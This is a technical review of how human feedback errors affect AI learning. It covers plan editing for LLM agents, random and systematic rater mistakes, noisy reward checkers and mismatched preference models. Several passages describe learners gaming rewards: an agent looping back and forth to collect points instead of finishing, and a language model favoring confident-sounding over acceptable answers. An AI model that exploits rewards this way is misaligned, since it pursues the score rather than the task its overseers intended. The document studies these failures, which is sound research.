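Language-model agents usually propose their own decomposition, and the person checks and edits it. The models make some of the same mistakes as people. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes users who could rewrite the messages that a team of AI agents sent one another. Plans were often at the wrong level of detail, so the agent carrying them out had to guess what they meant. The users' most common edit was to add more specific instructions. Some users cut a task down to its first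 part to see whether the agents could do that part.

People are not always good at spotting which plans need editing. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this with 248 online participants and an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model. The assistant wrote plans for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, and about half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. The program turned each main step into exactly one action, so if a step described two actions, one could get lost. A tutorial explained this rule.

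The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. The table covers participants who had no further control once the assistant began to act:

| Task | Plan quality without editing | With editing | Correct results without editing | With editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
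| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing helped with the currency task, where the model had put two transactions into one step. Without editing, the assistant always missed one of them. Splitting the step would have fixed this, and the interface had a button for it, but only about one in ten people got a correct result. Editing lowered the quality of the repair plan and of all three plans that had been perfect. When the analysis included participants who could also intervene while the assistant was acting, the effects on final results were statistically significant for only two tasks. Results improved on the currency task and got worse on the alarm task.

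The numbers probably understate the harm, because the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans. Participants used the delete button 394 times, compared with 183 additions and 126 splits. One complained that the plans were "far, far too detailed", and some asked for an undo button. People may have deleted details that looked unnecessary but the assistant needed. They were also poor at spotting faulty plans, since at least 79% of those who couldn't edit the three flawed plans said they trusted them.

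Across the study, the assistant got the right result 1.8% of the time when a plan failed to cover the task or had two actions in one step. It got the right result 59% of the time when a plan had a mismatched action or wrong details, not far below the 66.7% for top-rated plans. Most of the worst plans probably came from the currency task, which partly explains the gap. Still, the gap fits the pattern at Brown, where a part that the learner can't use blocks the whole task and smaller faults may not matter. Newer models should write fewer plans like the one for the currency task, so editors would have less to fix but could still spoil a good plan.

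More advanced editing tools don't necessarily help. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, asked 13 people at an industrial research lab to repair faulty plans shown as diagrams of linked steps. All used language models at least daily, so they were not typical lay users. With basic tools, they could edit individual steps or ask the model to revise the entire plan. Advanced tools also let them merge or split steps and ask for a revision of just one part. Participants produced slightly better plans with the basic tools, but the difference was too small to establish with 13 people.

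A separate test of the planning model suggests why revising only one part of a plan is risky. In that test, He and colleagues damaged plans for solving math problems and told the model how to repair them. When the repair required a new step, the revised plan gave the right answer 86% of the time if the model rewrote the whole plan, but 13% of the time if it saw and rewrote just the selected part, which had to keep the same inputs and outputs. Rewriting just that part left the rest of the plan intact, but the new step often didn't fit into it. In the user study, people also checked intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired, they accepted answers that merely looked plausible.

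One participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* wanted to "plan, test, observe" before revising a plan, which that study didn't allow. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does. In the study, 35 people directed two robot arms in kitchen tasks such as setting a table. GPT 5.1 turned their instructions into a plan, which they could watch in a realistic simulation before running it on the robot. Each person tried three versions of the system: one hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one showed every step and allowed edits.

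People revised their plans an average of 6.9 times with the full version, compared with 3.7 times when the plan was hidden. They felt more in control with the full version than with the hidden plan, but found the work more demanding than when they saw only the main steps. The extra workload was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest task. One participant said that editing in that task "seemed unnecessary" because the positions were already correct. The three versions didn't differ significantly in how much of the task the robot completed.

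Many of these people split the task without being asked. Twenty-one tried each part separately and then combined the parts in one instruction. For example, they might try "move the cup into the box", then the other cup, then the bowl, and then all three. Ten built up a single instruction one part at a time, and 28 described the whole task at once and adjusted the details. Some people used more than one approach.

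SHRIMP's users still had to put the whole task into their final instruction, so the separate parts served a different purpose from the lessons at Brown, which they resemble. Schroder and colleagues think people used the small steps to learn how the system worked. Learning this is difficult when the system is inconsistent, and six participants reported that similar instructions had produced different plans. One had succeeded in the first trial and failed in the next two, "despite giving the same prompts", and couldn't tell why.

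## What random mistakes do to learning

A faulty plan can block the Brown program completely, but a wrong button press only adds a strike. If wrong presses are random, a learner that adds up many signals can succeed even when a third of them are wrong, because each signal only has to be right more than half the time. Learning takes longer as the error rate approaches one half, because the learner needs more signals, and at one half no number of signals is enough.

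### What the Brown theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues proved that a learner can always find the target task if the trainer makes at most n errors. The program in their proof, which is simpler than the one in their experiments, tests one candidate task at a time. It has the robot follow that task's best policy for m steps, where m is the number of steps needed to tell two tasks apart. It repeats this test 2n + 1 times and counts each "bad" from the trainer against that task.

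If the candidate is wrong, the robot makes at least one wrong move in every run, so the candidate should get at least 2n + 1 strikes. The trainer can miss at most n of them by mistakenly pressing "good", which leaves at least n + 1. The correct candidate should get no strikes and can get at most n by mistake. The program can therefore reject every candidate with more than n strikes, which leaves only the correct one.

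Testing one candidate produces (2n + 1)m signals, and n of them may be wrong. The tolerated error rate is

ρ = n / ((2n + 1)m) < 1/(2m).

The theorem's bound is below 25% when m is 2 and below 12.5% when m is 4, so the workers' 32.7% exceeds it for every m of 2 or more. The theorem would cover only tasks that a single move can tell apart. "Go to the table" and "go to the table, then to the fridge" call for the same moves until the robot reaches the table. If reaching the table takes three moves, m is at least 4. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the workers succeeded.

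The bound is strict because it covers the worst case. A wrong candidate may be detectable on only one move in every m. A trainer who misjudged that move in just over half of the runs would keep the wrong candidate from being ruled out, while getting only about 1/(2m) of all signals wrong. Wang and colleagues note that their actual program should tolerate more errors because each signal tests many candidates at once, but they don't prove how many more.

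### Why random errors cancel out

Random errors rarely occur where they would do the most harm. The following calculation, which is not in the Brown paper, assumes that each signal has the same independent chance e of being wrong.

Take the target and one rival, and let d be the fraction of moves on which they call for different buttons. Only these moves affect the gap in strikes, which a correct press widens by one and a wrong press narrows by one. On average, each signal therefore gives the rival

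d(1 − e) − de = d(1 − 2e)

more strikes than the target. With e = 0.327 and d = 0.5, this is 0.173, or about 17 strikes per 100 signals.

The rival can still win by luck if more than half of the signals on which the two differ are wrong. The binomial distribution gives the chance of this:

| Signals on which target and rival differ | Total signals if d = 0.5 | Rival ahead | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
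| 20 | about 40 | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 100 | about 200 | 0.012% | 0.014% |

With 20 candidates in a first lesson, the target has 19 rivals. The chance that at least one of them is ahead is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is 62% after each rival has had 20 signals that distinguish it from the target, and 0.2% after 100. The true figure after 20 signals is below 62%, because the same mistaken presses can put several rivals ahead at once, but 20 signals could easily be too few.

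Adding still more rivals costs surprisingly little. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any of K rivals ties with the target or beats it is at most δ once each rival has differed from the target on

N = 2 ln(K/δ) / (1 − 2e)²

signals. For 19 rivals and a 5% risk, N is about 99. For 190 rivals, it is about 138. The error rate matters far more, since raising e from 32.7% to 45% multiplies N by 12, and raising it to 49% multiplies N by about 300.

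We can roughly compare this with the workers' results. If they gave about 246 signals per mission over three or four lessons, they gave about 70 per lesson, and a rival with d = 0.5 would differ from the target on about 35 of those. Such a rival would finish ahead of the target 1.7% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 19 such rivals would do so is at most 32%. Random errors at the measured rate would therefore allow frequent success with some failures. The workers' results fit that pattern, but this doesn't show that their errors were random.

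Some rivals also have a much smaller d, and the program can need many more signals to rule them out. An example is "reach the charger" when the target is "reach the charger without touching the table".

### Simulated trainers

Wang and colleagues tested random errors by simulating two trainers, one who got 32.7% of signals wrong and one who made no mistakes. Each taught the four basic tasks to the Brown program, TAMER and COACH, with ten rounds per algorithm. A round ended when the learner completed three perfect attempts in a row. The Brown program needed far less feedback than the other two even without errors, and its advantage grew when the trainer made mistakes. It also learned all five missions when the simulated trainer taught them in parts, while TAMER and COACH learned none.

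The comparison favors the Brown program. It had a map and a list of candidates that included the target, so it could use each signal to learn about the robot's behavior everywhere on the board. TAMER and COACH had neither. To let them represent tasks that unfold in time, the researchers expanded the robot's state to include the order in which it had visited the four objects. There are 65 possible orders, counting incomplete ones, which combine with the 25 cells to make up to 1,625 states. A learner that handles each state separately gets few signals for any one of them, so mistakes are hard to average out. The result shows the value of a good list of candidates more than a general weakness in TAMER or COACH.

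Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, measured how the cost of random errors grows. Their simulated robot learned to sort objects by appearance and to find its way through a maze. After every action, a simulated teacher said whether the action was correct, and the program raised or lowered its preference for that action in that state. The table shows how many steps it took for 99% of 1,000 training sessions to succeed:

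| Wrong signals | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | Did not succeed | Did not succeed |

At a 30% error rate, the robot still learned both tasks, but it took 8 times as long to learn sorting and 14 times as long to learn the maze. The factor 1/(1 − 2e)² from the strike calculation predicts about 6 times. The steeper rise makes sense because these figures describe nearly the slowest sessions, and one unlucky state can delay the whole task.

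Pooling signals across states made the robot much more tolerant of errors. In another version, the teacher also made a gesture for the right action, and the robot had to work out what each gesture meant. It could learn a gesture's meaning from every state in which the teacher used it. With correct gestures and 30% wrong feedback, the robot needed only 643 steps for sorting and 135 for the maze.

### Why the limit is 50%

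A trainer with error rate e presses "good" after a correct move with probability 1 − e and after a wrong move with probability e. At e = 0.5, these probabilities are equal, so the learner gets the same mixture of praise and criticism whatever it does, and more signals don't help. The students who judged the car's actions got 51.5% of their signals wrong, slightly past this point.

When more than 50% of the signals are wrong, they become informative again, but they point the wrong way. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, simulated trainers of different accuracy for a small version of Pac-Man. Their program also learned from the game's own score, and used what it learned to estimate how often each trainer was right. Trainers who were right 20% of the time were about as useful as those who were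 right 80% of the time, because the program learned to reverse their feedback. When the researchers fixed the assumed accuracy at 80%, unreliable trainers did severe damage. The Brown program has no score to check the trainer against, so if most signals were wrong, the target would steadily fall behind.

Useless feedback doesn't have to ruin learning if the agent has another source of information. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to find an object in a maze in a copy of the video game Minecraft. The agent received rewards from the game and could follow a simulated adviser when it was unsure. With advice that was 50% accurate, which is chance in this set-up, it did about as well as an agent with no adviser. Najar and colleagues also added a task reward, but it didn't make up for feedback that came after every action and was wrong half the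 time. Their robot kept applying every signal, whereas Lin's agent could rely less on its adviser as it became more confident.

The 50% limit assumes that trainers misjudge correct and wrong moves equally often. If they don't, the overall error rate can be misleading. Suppose a trainer presses "good" after every move and 70% of the moves are correct. Only 30% of the signals are wrong, but they contain no information about which moves are better. What matters is the difference between how often correct moves and wrong moves earn praise:

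J = 1 − (share of wrong moves praised) − (share of correct moves criticized)

If mistaken praise and mistaken criticism both occur at rate e, J equals 1 − 2e, which is the factor in the strike calculation. The trainer who praises everything has a J of 0. We can't calculate J from the 32.7% figure at Brown because Wang and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of error.

### Slower learning or a worse result?

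Recent experiments on language models test the same idea on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a math or programming problem several times, and a program checks each attempt. Researchers can randomly reverse the program's results at a chosen rate and measure how these errors affect learning. Because the program replaces the human trainer, these experiments aren't evidence about how people err.

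Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether such errors only slow learning or also change where it ends. They studied a common method in which the model becomes more likely to give answers that score above the average of its other attempts at the same problem. In their analysis, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p eventually falls to 0, however small J is. Errors only make this take longer. If J is 0, training has no direction, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

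The experiment involved training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems, with five runs per error setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first try.

| Wrong answers rewarded | Correct answers rejected | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
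| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

An error rate of 32.7% in both directions would give a J of about 0.35, close to the two rows at 0.3. In those rows, the model improved about a fifth to two fifths as much as it did with a perfect checker.

Mistaken rewards did more harm than mistaken rejections with the same J, probably because most of the model's early answers were wrong. If the model started with a similar success rate on the training problems, a checker that rewarded 70% of wrong answers would misjudge about 61% of all answers, while one that rejected 70% of correct answers would misjudge only about 9%. The model still improved with the first checker, so a model can learn even when the checker misjudges more than half of all answers, if correct answers are rewarded more often than wrong ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found that mistaken rewards also did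 more harm at lower error rates. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 across six benchmarks with a clean checker, 47.8 when the checker rejected 10% of correct answers, and 46.8 when it accepted 10% of wrong ones.

Rad and colleagues stopped training after 1,410 steps, so their results show slower learning but not whether the noisy runs would have caught up. According to their analysis, they wouldn't if training included a KL penalty, which developers often add to discourage the model from drifting far from its original behavior. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Errors weaken the effect of the reward, so the model settles closer to where it started, however long it trains.

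How the errors are grouped also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. In the main experiment, they reversed the checker's verdicts on either all attempts at a problem or none of them. Late in training, the average score was 89.0 out of 100 with no verdicts reversed. At error rates up to 20%, the score was within one point of that, though the uncertainty at 20% was large enough that the true loss could have been nearly three points. The score was 2.0 points below 89.0 at a 30% error rate and substantially lower at 40%.

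Reversing individual attempts instead, at an error rate of 10%, lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4. When a whole group is reversed, the ranking of its attempts is inverted, but later correct groups cancel this out on average, again leaving a factor of 1 − 2e. Reversing single attempts scrambles the comparisons within each group. A person who occasionally presses the wrong button makes this second, more harmful kind of error, so the paper's title is too optimistic about human slips.

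In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. Such errors can also lower the final result if training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty. In one experiment they describe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a math test when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. In another study, with a fixed budget and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

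Results from Qwen models may make random errors look less harmful than they are. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of them, completely random rewards improved a Qwen model's math score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This apparent exception to the 50% limit largely disappeared on a newer test, and models from other families improved little or got worse. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the gain must have had another cause, and researchers disagree about what it was. The model may have already seen many of the test questions, or the training method may have strengthened habits it already had.

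### Wrong labels in preference data

A trainer who misjudges a robot's move may judge a similar one correctly a minute later, but in preference training a wrong label can stay in the dataset, and the model may train on it in every pass. Plesner and colleagues generated new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so their results don't cover errors that persist.

The published losses in accuracy vary widely. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models after replacing a quarter, half or all of their training labels with random ones. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80.4% with a quarter replaced, close to the result with clean labels. It fell to 75.7% with half replaced and 53.2% with all replaced, where guessing would give 50%. In a choice between two answers, a random label is right half the time, so replacing half the labels makes only about a quarter of them wrong.

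*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a much larger effect from a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, in which a 10% increase in the rate of reversed preferences could reduce the trained model's win rate by 30%. A win rate measures how often a model's answers beat another model's, so it isn't directly comparable with a reward model's accuracy. Still, a small drop in a reward model's benchmark accuracy is weak evidence that a chatbot trained on the same labels would be fine.

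Developers can correct for random errors if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. If ε is the chance that a label is reversed, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × (loss with the label as given) − ε × (loss with the label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

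On average, this equals the loss that correct labels would have given. But the division magnifies chance fluctuations, by a factor of nearly three at the Brown error rate, and at a 50% error rate the formula divides by zero. The guide puts most real labeling noise between 5% and 20%. The online workers who checked Gemini's sentences got 24.9% of their answers wrong, which is above that range.

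## What consistent mistakes do to learning

Random errors cancel out over many signals, but a consistent error favors the same wrong task every time, so more feedback widens that task's lead. Suppose a trainer teaching the strike-counting program from Brown gets 10% of all signals wrong, but every error falls on the 15% of moves that distinguish the target task from one rival task. Two-thirds of the signals on those moves are then wrong, so the target falls 5 strikes further behind the rival with every 100 signals and is 50 strikes behind after 1,000.

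### The robot that started in the wrong place

Most workers at Brown failed to teach the robot to "start at the fridge and stay there" (□fridge). From the logs, Wang thought workers weren't sure what to press when the robot started elsewhere. Some praised it for approaching the fridge.

The table shows where the strikes would fall for the target and its closest rival, "go to the fridge" (◇fridge). It assumes that an ideal trainer presses "good" whenever all moves are equally good, and that the task restarts each time the worker puts the robot down.

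| What the robot does | Worker presses | □fridge calls for | ◇fridge calls for | Strike against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts elsewhere, moves toward the fridge | Good | Good | Good | Neither |
| Starts elsewhere, moves away from the fridge | Bad | Good | Bad | □fridge |
| Starts elsewhere, reaches the fridge, then leaves | Bad | Good | Good | Both |
| Starts at the fridge, stays | Good | Good | Good | Neither |
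| Starts at the fridge, leaves | Bad | Bad | Good | ◇fridge |

Under these assumptions, praise does no harm, but pressing "bad" when the robot wanders off does. If the robot started away from the fridge, it has already broken □fridge, so all moves are equal under that formula and the correct button is "good". Feedback counts against the rival only when the robot starts at the fridge and leaves. That can happen only once per placement, because □fridge is false as soon as the robot has left. A worker who has criticized the robot five times for wandering off must therefore put it at the fridge and see it leave five times just to bring the two formulas level. If the program instead picks one move, such as staying put, as the best when all are equal, even praise for approaching the fridge counts against the target.

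These workers' feedback best fits a third task, "go to the fridge and stay there" (◇□fridge). The templates can build that formula only from one learned in an earlier lesson. Each basic task was a single lesson, so the formula wasn't on the list, and the program had no candidate that matched what the workers were teaching.

Workers who succeeded in at least three of their four rounds picked up and moved the robot 21 times on average, compared with 9 times for the others. Wang's explanation is that a new starting position can separate candidates that agreed until then. But more varied practice wouldn't necessarily have helped with □fridge, because only a placement on the fridge can count in the target's favor, while any other placement gives the worker new chances to add strikes against it.

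### Perfect feedback for a different learner

A learner can also fail when the trainer never slips, if it misreads what the signals mean. Wang's thesis tests this in a simulated grid of eight by five cells. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the next corner along the long side, without entering the six cells between them. The shortest permitted route takes nine moves. A simulated trainer used one of three styles:

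- Task feedback gives +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden cell and 0 for everything else.
- Action feedback adds +1 for every move that matches the best policy.
- Improvement feedback is the advantage of the move over the agent's current policy, which is what COACH assumes people give. The trainer gave it on about half of the steps.

Each learner had 99 runs with each style, and an episode ended after 1,000 steps if the agent hadn't reached the goal.

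| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Did poorly, unless each signal also counted for earlier moves |
| Action | Failed | Learned, slightly better than COACH | Learned |
| Improvement | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved in 100 episodes | Did best |

TAMER learns poorly from task feedback because it doesn't add up future signals. The +5 at the goal affects only its prediction for the last move, and the feedback doesn't distinguish one harmless move from another anywhere else.

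Q-learning fails under action feedback because it learns to go back and forth to collect rewards. A correct move gets +1 and a step back to a permitted cell gets 0. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, repeating this loop forever is worth about 50, far more than the +5 for finishing.

Improvement feedback causes trouble for both because the same move can earn praise early and criticism later. The version of TAMER in this test kept a running total of the signals for each move, so early praise probably kept the agent choosing moves it should have abandoned. Sparse feedback may also have contributed, since the main test supplied improvement feedback on only about 50% of steps. In a separate comparison, TAMER didn't converge when it received this feedback on fewer than 60% of steps, while COACH performed steadily from 30% upward.

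These results show that a mismatch between the trainer's feedback style and the one a learner was designed for can be enough to make the learner fail, even if the trainer never presses a button carelessly. They don't show which learner suits people best, because each learner did well with its intended style, and the simulated trainer calculated the exact advantage of each move, which no person could do.

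### Two models of what people prefer

When a trainer compares two short clips of behavior, the learner's preference model is a similar assumption and can be wrong in the same way.

The most common model assumes that people compare clips by partial return, which is the sum of the rewards earned within a clip. The chance of choosing the worse clip is again 1/(1 + e^(βd)), where β is set to 1 and d is the difference in partial return.

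Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. Regret measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones:

regret = sum over the clip of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\* and Q\* are the V and Q from COACH's advantage, calculated for the best policy instead of the agent's current one. The formula for choices stays the same, with d as the difference in regret.

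In a deterministic environment, regret equals V\* at the start of the clip, minus the partial return, minus V\* at the end. Unlike partial return, regret therefore accounts for where the agent ends up.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues) uses a delivery game in which the two models can predict different preferences. A vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. Suppose it starts five moves from the goal, with two coins two and three cells away in the opposite direction. Two clips each show three moves from this start. In clip A, the vehicle drives away from the goal and collects both coins. In clip B, it drives toward the goal.

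| | Clip A: coins | Clip B: toward the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Moves from the goal at the end | 8 | 2 |
| Best possible reward from there | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible reward from the start | 45 | 45 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1) − 42 = 4 | 45 − (−3) − 48 = 0 |

Under the partial-return model, people choose clip A 88% of the time. Under the regret model, they choose clip B 98% of the time.

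Now suppose people follow regret and the learner assumes partial return. The learner is given that the reward depends on moves, coins and the goal, but it must estimate how much each is worth. Both clips have three moves and neither reaches the goal, so only the coins can explain why people prefer B. To match a 98% preference, the two coins together must be worth −4, so the learner estimates that each is worth −2 points. More answers make this estimate more precise but don't correct it. If two routes to the goal are equally short, the vehicle will take the one without a coin.

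The opposite mismatch does more harm in this example. If people judge by partial return but the learner assumes they judge by regret, it has to find rewards that make driving away the better decision. Valuing each coin at 4 points does this, and the vehicle then makes the detour, which loses 4 points per trip under the true rewards.

Even with the right model, people's choices may not contain enough information. In an example by Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risk is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. Someone who always chooses the higher partial return prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so even infinitely many of their choices can't show which action is best. A little random inconsistency would help, because how often they made each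 choice would then depend on the size of the prize. Choosing by regret avoids the problem, because people then rank the decision to take the risk and not its outcome.

The 2022 paper also reports that regret predicted online workers' choices in a delivery game better than partial return did, and that learners assuming regret tended to end up with better policies. Regret probably doesn't fully explain people's choices, since it assumes that they can recognize the best decision, which becomes less plausible as the task gets harder.

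### Why the wrong model often works

Learners that assume partial return have nevertheless been successful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. When people's preferences follow regret, a flexible learner that assumes partial return estimates the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), and wrongly uses it as the reward.

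In the delivery game, a flexible learner could value each move separately instead of assigning one reward to all coins. With enough comparisons, it would give 0 to a move toward the goal, −1 to a move away that collects a coin, and −2 to any other move away. These aren't the true rewards, but a vehicle that maximizes them still drives straight to the goal. In general, the mistake leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the best action in every state has a value of exactly 0. The mistake can even speed up learning, because each move's value shows immediately whether the move was right.

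However, the comparisons don't determine that zero point. Adding 1.5 to the value of every move adds 4.5 to both clips, so it doesn't change which clip scores higher. But a move toward the goal is now worth +1.5 and a move back −0.5, so the vehicle gains a point each time it goes back and forth and has no incentive to reach the goal.

The researchers compared two ways of using the learned values in 90 small grid worlds, with simulated people whose feedback was based on regret. One learner took the action with the highest value, and the other treated the values as rewards to accumulate. The two learners performed equally well in 1,005 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the researchers correctly predicted the better learner from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total. They could reduce the problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a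 reward of 0 for each further step. This moved the highest values closer to zero, but not all the way.

The difference between the two preference models mostly doesn't matter for language models used as chatbots, because developers usually train them to maximize the score of a single answer, and both preference models then lead to the same procedure. It matters more for agents that take many steps before anyone judges the result.

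### What raters believe about the agent

Both preference models ignore what the trainer thinks the agent can do. Someone comparing two videos of a self-driving car might prefer the short road along a cliff if they think the car drives perfectly, and the long way around if they don't. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the best policy in the regret model with the policy the trainer expects the agent to follow after training.

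They prove a limit on the harm from a mistaken belief. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained agent's expected return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ).

The mistake can make the agent choose an action that is worse by at most δ, and discounting limits how much repeated visits to that state can add to the loss. If the rater misjudges one action in each of several states, the limit depends on the largest δ. The proof assumes that the rater compares single moves without random error, and that the agent learns a separate action for each state and follows every preference.

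The limit can be very loose. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one, after which it chooses between +10 and −10. If the rater expects the agent to choose +10 but it always chooses −10, the agent loses about 10 points because of the rater's mistake. With γ = 0.99, δ is about 20 and the theorem's limit on the loss is nearly 2,000.

To see whether beliefs affect real choices, the researchers recruited 259 people online and kept 138 for the analysis, 46 in each of three groups. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

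People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). If we draw one person at random from each group, the crash viewer is more likely to have given the more cautious answers, by 31 percentage points. The group that saw no video didn't differ reliably from either. The analysis used only answers that people said they were extremely confident in, so the effect on other answers could differ. Still, one video shown to every rater could push a whole dataset in one direction, and recruiting more raters wouldn't correct it.

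A simulation tested what such beliefs do to learning. An agent crossed a board of seven by seven cells with a goal worth 200 points and two cliffs worth −200 each, losing a point for each ordinary step. The agent moved at random some of the time, and the simulated rater judged its routes while assuming a certain share of random moves. The table shows the average return after training:

| Share of random moves the rater assumed | Agent never random | Random 10% of the time | Random 30% | Random 50% |
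|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 3.1 | −4.1 | −8.5 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 1.5 | −4.9 | −10.9 |
| 30% | 1.7 | −0.9 | −3.7 | −8.2 |
| 50% | 3.5 | −0.3 | −4.1 | −7.4 |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, where the agent moved at random 10% of the time, a rater who assumed perfect control did better than one who knew the truth. Larger misjudgments weren't always worse than smaller ones. The returns are also surprisingly low, since an agent that never moves at random should score close to 190 by walking to the goal. The experiment supports the idea that a rater's beliefs matter, but gives little evidence of how much.

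### How sensitive learning is to small systematic errors

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming and one reassuring result about this for learning from demonstrations.

In any task with a continuous range of actions, however small a difference we allow between real and assumed behavior, some possible person within that limit would give demonstrations that lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. The proof constructs this person by changing the assumed behavior only at the exact actions in the data. In one example, the learner sees a single choice of a number between 0 and 1. If the true reward has one particular form, the imagined person is a billion times more likely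 than expected to choose from a tiny interval around that number. The interval can be so narrow that overall behavior hardly changes, but the observed choice is now far stronger evidence for that reward than the learner assumes. Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match the data so precisely.

The reassuring result rules out such quirks. It requires, roughly, that if raising a reward makes someone less likely to choose an action, raising it further never makes them more likely to choose it again. In that case,

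expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

where c measures how sharply behavior responds to the reward. The error in the model is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Since the left side is a squared error, a model with a quarter of the error guarantees only half the distance from the true reward.

Experiments were consistent with the second result. Hong and colleagues simulated people who overestimated their control over a slippery grid world, people who focused too much on nearby rewards, and beginners at the video game Lunar Lander. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. As the researchers made the learner's model of the players more accurate, its estimate of the pad's location improved steadily, and small modeling errors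 did not appear to cause large mistakes. However, the learner had to infer only this one number, and the researchers note that even a small error in the reward could lead to bad behavior in a new environment.

Larger errors in the learner's model of the person can do serious harm. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know what kind of irrationality a simulated person has with learners that assume the person is nearly rational. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so it walked to a poor reward nearby instead of a better one farther away. A learner that assumed this person was nearly rational concluded that the two rewards were about equally good.

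Some systematic errors can also greatly increase the number of comparisons needed for learning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyzes the usual model of comparisons and finds that the number needed for n options grows in proportion to n log n if the model is exactly right, but in proportion to n² if it is even slightly wrong in the worst possible way. For 500 options, ignoring constant factors, that is an increase from about 3,100 comparisons to 250,000. This is another worst case, and the paper describes a limit for large n, not a sudden change at any realistic size.

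People who rate a language model's answers may consistently reward a feature unrelated to quality, such as a confident tone. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer is, s is the irrelevant feature and α is the weight on quality. Suppose α is 0.7. A plain answer with q = 0.8 and s = 0 scores 0.56, while a confident one with q = 0.6 and s = 1 scores 0.72. A model that starts out giving each answer half the time produces acceptable answers 70% of the time. Training it to maximize the score makes it favor the confident answer, which pushes that rate toward 60%. More labels from the same raters would measure their preference for confidence more accurately but would not remove it.

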